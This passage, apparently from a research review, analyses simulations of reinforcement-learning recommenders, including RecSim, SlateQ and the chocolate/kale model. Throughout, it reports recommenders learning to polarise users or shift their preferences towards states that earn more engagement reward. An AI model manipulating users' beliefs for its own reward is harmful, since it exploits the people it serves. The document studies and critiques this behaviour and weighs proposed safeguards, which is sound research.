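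Evans and Kasirzadeh stored these estimates in a table rather than a neural network because there is a proof that the table version converges towards the best policy. The proof assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The six counts do not strictly meet this assumption, because they omit the order of the posts, which carries some information about the user.

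### What the recommender learned

Over 10,000 test episodes with each type of user, the learned policy for left-wing users had three phases:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the episode, it showed centrist and left-wing posts, and the clicks indicated which kind of user it was dealing with.
2. For roughly the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, although she was unlikely to click on them.
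3. For the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts, which she was now more likely to click.

The pattern for right-wing users was the mirror image. The policy also worked on types of user absent from training, including one with probabilities of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.35 for left-wing, centrist and right-wing posts.

Centrists saw a mixture of posts in proportion to their initial preferences. This suggests that the recommender often could not distinguish centrists from other users, because the best policy for an identified centrist is to show only centrist posts, which yields 0.4 clicks per step, while a proportional mixture yields 0.3. Evans and Kasirzadeh instead interpret the mixture as evidence that the recommender had inferred that it could not influence centrists.

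Evans and Kasirzadeh compared the Q-learner with a simple baseline policy that picks sources at random for the first ten steps, then always uses the source with the highest click rate so far. The baseline earned a similar number of clicks without using a polarising strategy, so comparing clicks alone would show little difference between the two policies. Yet when they retrained the Q-learner several times, it converged on the polarising strategy each time.

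### When polarising pays

The click probabilities explain the timing of the strategy and its small advantage. Showing a right-wing post to the strong-left user yields 0.1 expected clicks instead of 0.4, a loss of 0.3. The post also raises her chance of clicking on each later left-wing post by 5.5 per cent of 0.4, or 0.022, so it takes fourteen such posts to recover the loss.

More generally, let $a$ be a user's chance of clicking on posts from her own side and $b$ her chance of clicking on posts from the other side. Ignoring the slight discount, one opposing post pays for itself if the number of own-side posts still to come is greater than

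$$\frac{a-b}{0.055\,a} = \frac{1 - b/a}{0.055}.$$

The recommender makes up the loss after 13 posts with the moderate-left user. With the user whose probabilities are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.35, it takes only eight, because she clicks on opposing posts fairly often and the recommender therefore loses fewer clicks while polarising her.

If the user were identified as strong-left from the start, and every opposing post had the average effect, the best plan would be to show 11 right-wing posts followed by 19 left-wing ones. This would produce 14.8 expected clicks, compared with 12 from showing only left-wing posts. But the recommender must first identify the user. If that takes eight steps, the best plan for the remaining steps is about seven right-wing posts and then 15 left-wing ones, which matches the second and third phases of the learned policy. The seven right-wing posts lose 2.1 clicks and the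 later posts gain an extra 2.7, so polarising the user adds only about 0.6 clicks over the episode. This helps explain why the baseline could do about as well.

The gain from polarising the strong-left user depends on the settings. In an episode of 14 steps or fewer, there is no net gain. With a discount factor of 0.9, there would be none even if the episode never ended. If an opposing post raised her click probability by 1 per cent instead of 5.5, recovering the loss would take 75 later posts.

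### How much the transition probabilities supply

With the published settings, the formula gives at most 18.2 posts, even for a user who never clicks on the other side. At the first step, 29 posts are still to come, so showing an early opposing post increases the learner's expected total reward for every left-wing or right-wing user who is not already close to the 0.75 limit. The drift rule and the episode length guarantee this incentive before any training, and also make the strategy likely to work on new users.

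Evans and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the drift rule greatly simplifies polarisation. They modelled it on a field experiment reported in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018). In that experiment, Bail, Argyle and colleagues paid Democrats and Republicans to spend a month following a Twitter bot that exposed them to messages from political opponents. The experiment measured people's views on social policy, whereas the drift rule changes how often simulated users click on posts from their own side. The simulation therefore assumes that someone whose views harden will also click more, which is why polarising users increases the recommender's reward. It also leaves out ways in which opposing posts might reduce engagement, such as irritating users until they leave.

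The policy also looks less polarising compared with a random recommender, the usual baseline for an induced preference shift. Evans and Kasirzadeh plot the posts shown and the clicks earned, but how far preferences move can be estimated from the drift rule. The strong-left user starts with a 0.40 chance of clicking on a left-wing post. Seven right-wing posts raise that chance to about 0.58. The paper's baseline policy shows her three or four right-wing posts during its random phase, which raises it to about 0.48. A recommender that picked at random throughout would show her ten on average and raise it to about 0.67.

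By that standard, the learned policy polarises her less than random recommendations do. It still counts as tampering under the paper's definition, which compares it with a policy trained in a simulation where opposing posts have no effect. That policy would gain nothing by showing her right-wing posts once it had identified her. The random baseline measures how much the recommender changes people, while the paper's definition tests whether it chooses posts because of the change they cause.

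The simulation gives good evidence on the second question. The Q-learner received only counts of posts and clicks. It never observed users' preferences and had no information that they could change, yet it learned to give up reward for several steps and recover it much later. Exploration cannot easily explain the right-wing posts, because they come after the recommender has identified the user. The result shows that a standard algorithm can find and use a way of changing people that increases its reward, even when the gain is small and their opinions are hidden from it.

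### From the simulation to real platforms

Evans and Kasirzadeh also conclude that user tampering is "almost unavoidably learnable" for any commercially viable media recommender built entirely with reinforcement learning. Such a recommender needs a record of how users responded to earlier posts to plan ahead, and a commercial platform will reward it at least partly for engagement. They argue that because posts affect opinions and opinions affect engagement, the recommender can increase its reward by manipulating opinions. They consider it implausible that platforms would switch to a measure of success that ignores engagement, such as users' well-being.

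The last step of this argument does not follow. Their own definition makes tampering learnable only if some influence on opinions would increase reward, and a causal path from posts through opinions to clicks does not establish that. The drift rule makes it true in the simulation, but it would have to be measured on a real platform. In *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*, a talk given about eighteen months after the paper first appeared, Carroll (2023) still treated as open whether recommendations are enough to manipulate users and whether real systems would act on the incentive.

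A later simulation shows how much depends on whether polarised users click more. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis inspired by the paper, gives each user a belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Posts fairly close to a user's belief pull it towards them, and posts more than one unit away push it away. Users who see too many posts they don't like may leave. The chance of a click depends on the distance between the post and the user's belief, so an extreme user who sees extreme posts clicks no more often than a moderate who sees moderate ones.

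The recommender was a deep Q-network, which estimates the values with a neural network. All the conditions in Evans and Kasirzadeh's argument held, because posts changed beliefs, beliefs affected clicks, and the recommender planned ahead using a record of past responses. When Sparr rewarded it for any click and penalised it when a user left, the average change in belief was small and the recommender avoided far-left and far-right posts. Users clicked on 60 per cent of its recommendations, and on 61 per cent of those from a hand-written policy that tried categories and then showed the most clicked one.

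The recommender could polarise users when doing so increased its reward. In another run, Sparr rewarded only clicks on far-left and far-right posts and trained the recommender for longer. It learned to first show mildly partisan users posts they agreed with, which made them more engaged and easier to influence, and then move on to extreme posts. Most users ended up near one of the two extremes.

Users' beliefs clustered into a few narrow bands even with the ordinary reward. The same happened under the hand-written policy, which did no planning, so the clustering may be a side effect of showing users posts close to what they already believe.

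## Users who drift towards preferences that are easy to satisfy

Under the ordinary reward, Sparr's recommender gained nothing extra by polarising people. In contrast, Carroll and colleagues built an environment in 2022 in which some preferences earn a recommender more reward than others. They used it to test a way to estimate, before deployment, how a recommender would change users' preferences, and to penalise changes that look suspect.

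### Preferences on a circle

A user's preferences here are an angle between 0 and 360 degrees, and every item has an angle too. An item's value to the user is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for an item 90 degrees away and −1 for an item in the opposite direction. In their conference slides, Carroll and colleagues use sensationalised news and dry journalism as examples of two positions in the preference space.

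The catalogue covers the circle evenly. The recommender chooses among six slates, each a mixture of content concentrated around a different angle. The user picks content of type $x$ with probability proportional to $P(x)\,e^{\beta x^\top u_t}$, where $P(x)$ is that type's share of the slate. She must pick something at every step, so counting clicks would give every recommender the same score. Training instead rewards the recommender with the expected value of what she picks.

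The parameter $\beta$, which sets how reliably a user picks what she values most, depends on her preferences. It has a low peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a high peak of 4 at 270 degrees. If a slate held equal amounts of everything, a user at 80 degrees would get an average value of 0.45 from her choices and a user at 270 degrees would get 0.86. Centring the slate on the user's preferences, with the 60-degree spread used in the experiments, narrows the gap by raising these averages to 0.74 and 0.89.

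Users who prefer content at 270 degrees make fewer choices that don't suit them, so a recommender trained on total reward over many steps gains by moving users there, even though the content is no better than the rest. Russell makes this argument about predictable users. If $\beta$ were the same everywhere, all preferences would be about equally easy to satisfy, and the recommender would gain little by moving users.

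### Why users move

The drift rule comes from economics. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, propose that people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. Someone considering a new worldview weighs how satisfied she would be once she held it against how the result looks from her present one. If $\alpha$ is her present worldview, $\alpha'$ a possible new one and $z(\alpha')$ what she would do if she held it, she maximises

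$$\lambda\, U(\alpha, z(\alpha')) + (1-\lambda)\, U(\alpha', z(\alpha')).$$

Bernheim and colleagues prove that, in a case with two possible actions and worldviews on a scale from 0 to 1, the best new worldview is always either 0 or 1.

Carroll and colleagues set $\lambda$ at 0.9, so their users give nine tenths of the weight to their present preferences. A user expects the next slate to resemble the current one, with its commonest content exaggerated. The program cubes each item's share and rescales, so after a slate with 60 per cent of one type and 40 per cent of another she expects 77 and 23 per cent. She then values each possible new preference $u'$ at

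$$V(u') = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda\, x^\top u_t + (1-\lambda)\, x^\top u'\right],$$

where $x$ is an item from the slate she expects. She adopts $u'$ with a probability that rises exponentially with $V(u')$, so the drift is random but leans towards convenience.

The printed formula draws $x$ directly from the expected slate. The term with the user's present preferences would then be the same for every $u'$, so it would make no difference. In the economic theory, the person acts on her new preferences, and reading the formula this way also explains why users in the simulation gather where $\beta$ is high.

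On that reading, suppose a user expects equal amounts of everything. If her choices under new preferences would bring an average value $A$, she values moving to those preferences, through an angle $\Delta$, at $A(0.9\cos\Delta + 0.1)$. A move of 10 degrees therefore appeals to her if it raises $A$ by at least 1.4 per cent, while a move of 50 degrees must raise it by at least 47 per cent. As a result, users tend to move in small steps towards a nearby peak.

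Users' preferences start around 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20. The low peak is 50 degrees away and the high peak is 140 degrees away. With random recommendations, most users drift to the low peak. A recommender can move them towards the high peak instead by filling its slates with content from that side. This changes what users expect to see, and so which preferences seem easy to satisfy.

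### Learning the drift rule from logs

On a real platform nobody knows this rule, so Carroll and colleagues tried to learn it from records. Some methods already in use do something similar. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes a form of matrix factorisation that assumes tastes change linearly over time, and neural networks that predict the next item from the current session. Those methods are designed to predict what a user will choose next, whereas Carroll and colleagues wanted to predict what users would come to prefer under a recommender that nobody had yet deployed.

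They used 7,500 of 10,000 simulated ten-step histories for training and the rest for testing. The histories included the slates and the user's choices, but not her preferences. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, took each history as input and estimated the user's next preferences as a probability distribution. The choice model used that distribution to predict her next choice, and they trained the network so that these predictions matched the recorded choices.

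To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program has it pick a slate, draws the user's choice from the network's prediction, adds both to the history and repeats. Averaging over many runs gives the expected drift. Existing users have already changed under earlier recommenders, so another network infers their initial preferences from their later choices. The program can then estimate how those users would have changed if a different recommender had served them from the start.

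The network predicted preferences almost as well as an exact calculation using the true drift rule. It also reproduced the drift under a random recommender, which had not produced any of the training data. That test was fairly easy, though, because the recommender had shown the random recommender's evenly mixed slate 80 per cent of the time in half of the training histories, and had chosen among concentrated slates at random in the other half. A real platform's logs come mostly from recommenders that were already trying to raise engagement, and contain much less evidence about the effects of other slates. The network was less accurate at estimating how a past user's preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

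Like purchase records, these histories hold no separate evidence of what people wanted. Carroll and colleagues therefore assume that the choice model is known, and they consider an assumption of this kind nearly unavoidable. When they gave the network a moderately wrong choice model, its estimates remained good. Larger errors made the estimates worse, but also made the predicted choices fit the data less well, which a platform could observe and use to correct the choice model.

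### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts", changes in preferences that they trust not to be especially harmful, and flag anything that differs greatly from these for investigation. This avoids having to define unwanted changes directly. They use their two baselines as safe shifts. One keeps the user's initial preferences, $u_0$, and the other, the natural preference shift, gives her the preferences she would have had under a random recommender, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$. Ideally, the natural shift would be how her preferences would change if she could see and weigh all the content there is. Random slates approximate this by removing the recommender's influence over what she sees.

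The distance between a recommender's effect and a safe shift is the difference in how well the chosen items suit the two sets of preferences:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

Subtracting a multiple of this distance from engagement for each safe shift, and then rescaling, gives the penalised objective:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t + \nu_1\, x_t^\top u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right].$$

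The experiments weight all three terms equally. Farquhar and colleagues removed the incentive to change preferences. Here it remains in the first term, but the other two terms usually outweigh it.

Suppose a user started at 130 degrees and would have reached 80 with random recommendations. If she is still at 130, an item at 130 degrees scores $1 + 1 + 0.64 = 2.64$. If the recommender has moved her to 270, an item at 270 degrees scores $1 - 0.77 - 0.98 = -0.75$, so moving her there lowers the score. But if she has reached 270 anyway, the highest-scoring item is at 122 degrees, with a total of 0.89, even though she now values it at −0.85. The penalty has no term for how far she has moved, so it can reward showing people things they have come to dislike.

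### What the penalty changed

Carroll and colleagues first trained and scored the recommenders with the true drift rule, so that errors in the learned network would not affect the comparison. The table gives average totals over 1,000 runs.

| Preferences used to score the items | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
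| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, long-horizon training raised engagement by 31 per cent over short-sighted training. It also moved users' preferences into one region far from where they began, and the items users consumed had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender moved preferences in the same direction, but less far.

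The penalty removed most of this effect. It also cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30 per cent, to below that of the ordinary short-sighted recommender. The paper's text understates this drop as "slightly lower engagement". With the penalty, the items users chose suited their initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). The paper's measure of distance from the initial preferences is therefore negative, although a true distance cannot be.

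With the penalty in the objective, the long-horizon recommender scored well above the short-sighted one on both safe shifts, because it could take each slate's later effects into account. The penalised short-sighted recommender did better than the unpenalised short-sighted one on every measure, including engagement. Short-sighted training doesn't maximise total engagement, so changing its objective can raise the total by accident. Carroll and colleagues describe this recommender's behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

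### Judging recommenders with the learned network

A platform would have to use the learned network both to train recommenders and to score them. Carroll and colleagues compared the network's scores for four long-horizon recommenders with their true scores.

| Training users | Penalty | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True simulated users | No | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| True simulated users | Yes | 16.05 | 14.87 |
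| Learned network | No | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Learned network | Yes | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty worked almost as well when training used the learned network. The network also ranked both penalised recommenders far above both unpenalised ones. Carroll and colleagues say that the estimates preserve the order of the recommenders, but the order of the two penalised ones is reversed.

The largest error is for the most harmful recommender, the unpenalised one trained on the network. Its estimated sum is more than twice the true sum. The engagement estimate is nearly right, at 6.49 against a true value of 6.40. Most of the error comes from estimating the items' value under the preferences users would have had with random recommendations. The network estimates this value at 1.48, but the true value is −1.83.

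Here, a designer who used the network only to choose the better of two recommenders would have chosen correctly, but one who approved every recommender with an estimated sum above 7 would have approved the worst of the four.

### Objections to the experiment

Carroll and colleagues judge the penalised recommenders largely by the sum these were trained to maximise, so a high sum is weak evidence that users are better off. They also plot the preferences themselves, which stay closer to both safe shifts under the penalised long-horizon recommender, but training had rewarded that recommender for serving those same two sets of preferences. They defend the sum on the grounds that it hedges between several reasonable ideas of value, whereas training on engagement alone puts no penalty on changing preferences. The experiment does show that one recommender can serve all three versions of these users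 fairly well, but it doesn't independently test whether the sum measures anything users would care about.

Another problem with the baseline is that random recommendations also influence people. In this environment, they draw users from 130 degrees towards 80, where people choose a little more reliably, and the penalty treats that drift as safe. On a real platform, a random feed would reflect whatever creators upload, so if most uploads were sensational, a drift towards sensational content would count as natural. In Evans and Kasirzadeh's political simulation, random posts would polarise a strongly partisan user more than the trained recommender did.

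Carroll and colleagues reply that any recommender will have some influence, that random slates only approximate having no recommender, and that their list of safe shifts is incomplete. They treat a large distance from the list as a reason to look more closely, and accept that this will sometimes flag harmless recommenders. Their reply addresses false alarms better than missed harms, because the method would not flag a recommender that copies a harmful natural drift.

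Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge choosing the settings so that the recommender would have an incentive to manipulate users. That is reasonable for testing whether a detector can find manipulation, but it means that the unpenalised results don't show how often real recommenders have such an incentive. They add that real people's preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, and that learning how such preferences change might require far more data, from more varied recommenders.

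### Which version of the user should judge

The three scores in the experiment can disagree because they come from three versions of one person, and weighting them equally resolves the disagreement without justifying the choice. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine that choice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They assume that a designer knows everyone's preferences and how they change, so any remaining difficulty does not come from measurement.

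In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the system then does nothing, he returns to his natural state. He values exposure at −100 in his natural state and at 100 as a conspiracy theorist. No single policy is best by both sets of preferences, a situation they call normatively ambiguous. They also show that the mathematics cannot resolve this ambiguity, because a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome.

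They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose preferences score each step.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | Those she ends up with | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial | Those she starts with | Can lock them in, or make her unhappy later |
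| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on that course |
| Constrained real-time | Her current ones, with no departure from their natural course | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | Her current ones, with no regard for later steps | Limits the system and can still reward influence |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
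| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement come closest to the real-time objective. Bob's first exposure gives a reward of -100 and every later one gives +100, so exposing him increases total reward over three or more steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a sufficiently long horizon will always create an incentive to cause the change.

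Shortening the horizon is only a partial solution. It rules out slow forms of influence and leaves less time for influence to increase reward, but it also excludes long-term harms from the objective. Clickbait raises engagement at first and erodes trust later, so a recommender that optimizes only for the next step will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not.

Scoring by initial preferences protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him back if he changes his mind. This scoring can even reward changing the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him one, even though the person he has become values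 each further step at −10.

The 2022 penalised objective adds up real-time, initial and natural-shift scores, but it still has these problems. Suppose that Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and that doing nothing always scores 0. At the first step, exposure to conspiracy content scores positively under all three sets of preferences. After that, it scores 100 under his current preferences, 100 under his initial ones and −100 under his natural ones. The total is still positive, so a recommender that weights the three scores equally would keep him a conspiracy theorist.

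Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, the last objective in the table. It accepts a policy only if the policy does at least as well as inaction under every set of preferences the person could reach. It then excludes any accepted policy if another accepted policy does better under some of those preferences and no worse under the rest. This allows influence that every version of the person would welcome. For Bob it allows only inaction, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that such a result may be a reason to question whether to build the system. *Constructive Alignment* objects that the rule would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. A recommender also has no obvious way to do nothing, since a feed has to show its items in some order.

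*Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on influence instead of a single judge. It would cap the size of a preference shift and limit the conflict a system creates between a person's layers of preference, such as a wish to relax now and a commitment to her studies. It would also require "reflective endorsement", meaning that the person she becomes should not regret how she got there. Used alone, that requirement would have the same weakness as the final-preference objective, because someone whose preferences had changed thoroughly enough would not regret the change, so the cap has to rule such cases out.

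### Asking people

Most of these models leave out people's preferences about their own preferences. The 2024 formalism can represent them only indirectly, through how someone rates the system's actions, which Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that clicks cannot reveal such preferences at all. Someone who always clicks on celebrity gossip but wishes she didn't would have the same click record as someone who was happy with the habit. The paper concludes that a recommender designed to respect her wish would almost certainly have to ask her.

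*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) opposes treating every large change in preferences as manipulation. It suggests that a platform could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month and have the recommender take the answer into account. A shift would then count against the recommender if it conflicted with what users had said they wanted. A penalty based only on the size of the shift would treat a person who had deliberately taken up a new interest the same as someone the feed had worn down.

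Answers change over time too, and a later answer may be more considered or just less careful. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies unstable moral judgements, argues that a system should follow legitimate changes, such as those that reflect well-formed preferences, and may ignore others. It suggests reweighting the training data for legitimate changes and using noise-tolerant methods for random ones. The designer therefore needs to know why a person's answers changed, and a log of slates and clicks doesn't record that.

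The wording of a question can also change how users answer it. *Constructive Alignment* cites experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate. A platform that asked users what they wanted to want would have to choose the wording, and could test how different wordings affected engagement.

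## RecSim and environments in which long-term planning helps the user

In the simulations by Evans and Kasirzadeh and by Carroll and colleagues, recommenders that planned ahead got more reward by changing users in ways those users might object to. Planning can also help users. Someone who gets poor recommendations today may use the platform less next month, and only long-horizon training accounts for that drop in use. Researchers at Google built several environments around this idea.

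### A kit for building environments

Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *RECSIM*, introduced RecSim, a free software kit with four parts that a researcher can replace separately:

- The user model draws users with features such as interests, satisfaction and a time budget.
- The document model draws items with features such as topic, length and quality.
- The choice model decides which item on the slate, if any, the user consumes.
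- The transition model changes the user's state afterwards, and so contains any drift rule.

The researcher also decides which features the recommender can observe. Each user is simulated separately, so users never influence one another. Ie and colleagues did not aim for realism and advise against using the supplied environments as benchmarks, except for research on the specific effects those environments represent.

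In one of these environments, users' interests are hidden but never change. When topic mattered more than quality, users clicked 17.6 per cent of the time under a recommender that served the average user's tastes, and 25.2 per cent under UCB, which tries topics it is unsure about. Since tastes were fixed, the whole gain came from learning about users, so giving up some clicks early on can serve people better without changing their tastes.

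### Chocolate and kale

Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, designed the model behind RecSim's long-term satisfaction environment. It has two kinds of item. "Chocolate" is immediately engaging but lowers satisfaction over time, as provocative or distracting content might. "Kale" is less engaging but raises satisfaction. In the simplest version,

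$$p_{t+1} = \beta p_t \pm 1, \qquad s_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau p_t}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[g_t] = s_t\,\mu_a.$$

Here $p$ is the user's net exposure, which gains 1 after kale and loses 1 after chocolate, and $\beta$ sets how slowly past exposure fades. Satisfaction $s$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ sets how strongly it responds to exposure. Engagement $g$ has mean $\mu_a s$, where $\mu_a$ is higher for chocolate than for kale.

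Suppose $\beta = 0.9$, $\tau = 0.5$, and a user would spend 10 minutes on chocolate and 6 on kale if fully satisfied. She starts with no exposure, so her satisfaction is 0.5. The table gives her expected total minutes under three recommenders.

| Items served | Always chocolate | Three kale, one chocolate, repeated | Always kale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 11.6 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
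| 10 | 18.8 | 50.8 | 48.7 |
| 20 | 21.0 | 114.9 | 107.4 |
| Satisfaction after 20 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

A short-sighted recommender serves chocolate every time, because chocolate brings more minutes at any level of satisfaction. This recommender leads for the first three items and then falls far behind. The mixture of kale and chocolate beats constant kale because satisfaction cannot exceed 1, so more kale adds little once the user is nearly satisfied. Mladenov and colleagues likewise calculate that kale is the better recommendation when satisfaction is low, and chocolate is better above some level.

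### What makes planning helpful

The result depends on the last equation, in which satisfaction multiplies engagement. If engagement were $\mu_a$ alone, twenty chocolate items would produce 200 minutes of engagement, the mixture 140 and constant kale 120. A long-horizon recommender would then choose constant chocolate, even though satisfaction would still fall to 0.01.

Engagement may also depend only partly on satisfaction. If a share $c$ of it does, expected engagement is $(1-c+cs)\mu_a$. With the numbers above, the mixture produces more long-run engagement than constant chocolate only if $c$ is greater than about 0.32. Below that value, a longer planning horizon would not protect the user.

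A platform has another reason to keep users satisfied when they can leave. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) shows that choosing content for such users is mathematically equivalent to choosing it for users who can't leave, with future rewards discounted at a rate that changes over time.

The environment also connects $s$ to the user's welfare only by labelling it "satisfaction". In the equations, $s$ is a quantity that kale raises and that increases later engagement. If a designer called it "strength of habit", the same model would describe a recommender that serves less enjoyable items to make people dependent on the platform. The simulation shows that planning can increase $s$, but whether this helps the user depends on what $s$ represents.

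RecSim's programming tutorial *Developing an Environment* (2019) uses a more detailed version. Each item has a "kaleness" $k$ between 0 and 1, and consuming it changes exposure by $2k-1$ plus noise. The user picks each item on a slate with probability proportional to $e^{1-k}$, so she is about 2.7 times as likely to choose pure chocolate as pure kale. The recommender receives only a noisy measurement of her satisfaction.

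The tutorial's equation for watch time leaves out satisfaction, although the two are proportional according to the text. Under that equation, even a recommender that plans ahead would gain nothing by serving kale. The code includes satisfaction, but it reverses the kaleness scale in the rules for exposure and engagement while leaving it unchanged in the rule for clicks. As a result, the simulated users in the code prefer to click on items that raise their satisfaction, whereas those in the equations prefer chocolate.

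### When the benefit is hard to learn

Even when kale is the better long-term choice, a recommender may fail to learn this. One recommendation barely changes satisfaction, and its effects may be spread over tens of thousands of later steps. Mladenov and colleagues ran Q-learning ten times with noise added to the satisfaction reading. The estimated values of chocolate and kale were almost indistinguishable except at the highest satisfaction levels, and the resulting policies were very poor. Evans and Kasirzadeh's Q-learner had an easier task because its episodes were much shorter.

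Mladenov and colleagues address this by making the recommender commit to a kind of item: it either repeats each choice for a fixed number of steps or incurs a small penalty for switching. The effects of a good or bad choice then accumulate until they are large enough to distinguish from noise. In simulation, repetition produced policies almost as good as those learned when satisfaction was fully visible.

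### Interests that follow consumption

Only satisfaction changes in the chocolate and kale model. In *interest evolution*, another RecSim environment, consumption also changes what users want. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced this environment to test SlateQ, a method for long-horizon training with slates.

Of the 20 topics, 14 have low average quality and six have high average quality. A user's interest $I$ in each topic starts at a random value between −1 and 1 and determines what she picks. She sees an item's topic before choosing it but learns its quality only afterwards. The recommender has access to both, and to her interests.

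After a user consumes an item, her interest $I$ in its topic changes by $0.3\,|I|\,(1-|I|)$. It rises with probability $(1+I)/2$ and otherwise falls, so likes and dislikes both tend to grow stronger. For example, an interest of 0.5 rises to 0.575 three times out of four and otherwise falls to 0.425.

The published formula also has a minus sign that would weaken likes, contrary to the accompanying text, so the example uses only the formula's magnitude. Even with this change, an interest of 0 never moves and no interest changes sign, so a recommender could strengthen a mild liking for a high-quality topic but could not create a liking where none existed. The text says that neutral interests should change more than entrenched ones, which would be true if the step were $0.3\,(1-|I|)$.

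Planning is useful because recommending better items leaves time for more items in the session. Each user has a budget of 200 units of time, and an item uses 4 units minus about 1.06 times its quality. An item of quality 3 therefore uses 0.8 units, while one of quality −3 uses 7.2. If the sign of the quality term were reversed, the same training would favour the worst topics.

### How SlateQ values a slate

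At each step, the recommender fills a slate of three from ten candidates. With 20 topics there are 1,140 combinations of three different topics, too many to learn about efficiently one by one. SlateQ instead learns a long-term value $\bar Q(s,i)$ for each item $i$ when the user is in state $s$, and values a slate $A$ as

$$Q(s,A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s,A)\,\bar Q(s,i),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the user picks the item. This assumes that a slate affects her only through the item she chooses. It would not hold in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, where users react to posts they do not click.

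Ie and colleagues give a small example of what the formula implies. Item $a$ has a choice weight of 2 and a long-term value of 0.8. Two other items each have a weight of 1 and a value of 1, and choosing nothing has a weight of 1 and a value of 0. A slate with $a$ and one of the others is worth $2.6/4 = 0.65$. A slate with both of the others is worth $2/3$, so the best slate leaves out $a$, even though it is the item the user is most likely to click.

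They tested each recommender on 5,000 simulated users.

| Recommender | Average engagement per session | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 159.2 | −0.59 |
| Short-sighted | 166.3 | −0.54 |
| SlateQ with SARSA | 168.4 | −0.49 |
| SlateQ with Q-learning, best version | 174.6 | −0.31 |

SARSA learns the long-term value of the policy that produced its data and then improves that policy, whereas Q-learning aims directly for the best policy. Both achieved higher engagement and quality than short-sighted training. The best long-term version still beat short-sighted training, by 167.6 to 163.6, when users scanned the slate from top to bottom, although its training had assumed a different choice model.

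These figures do not show how much of the gain came from changing interests. High-quality items lengthen a session immediately, so a recommender trained for the long term could do better even if interests were fixed. Running the same comparison without the drift rule would separate the two effects.

### The test on YouTube

Ie and colleagues also tested SlateQ with SARSA on YouTube's home page for three weeks. A small share of users received its recommendations, while a control group received recommendations from the existing short-sighted recommender. Both recommenders used the same network structure and inputs, but SlateQ predicted engagement over a longer period, up to a fixed number of days, and gave less weight to later visits.

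Users in the SlateQ group had longer sessions throughout the test. The difference was statistically significant, though the text does not give its size. More of their engagement also came from items near the top of the slate.

The test shows that long-horizon training can work on a very large platform and increase the engagement it optimises. It is much weaker evidence that planning helped users, because it did not measure their satisfaction or preferences. SlateQ could have lengthened sessions by finding better videos, or by moving people towards interests that were easier to satisfy, as in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

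### Later simulators

Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *RecSim NG*, rebuilt the kit so that users, creators and sellers can all act and change in the same simulation. In one example, users' interests stay fixed while their satisfaction changes, and they drop out when it falls. The new version is also differentiable, meaning a program can calculate how small changes to its settings would alter the outcome. *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2021) presents fitting the simulator to observed data as one way to narrow the gap with real platforms, though the modeller still has to choose the form of the drift rule. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) judges the user models in RecSim, RecSim NG and similar toolkits too simple.

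*T-RECS* instead gives social scientists shared, tested code for studying how recommenders affect society, so that each team does not have to write its own. Its replication of Chaney and colleagues' study keeps users' tastes fixed.

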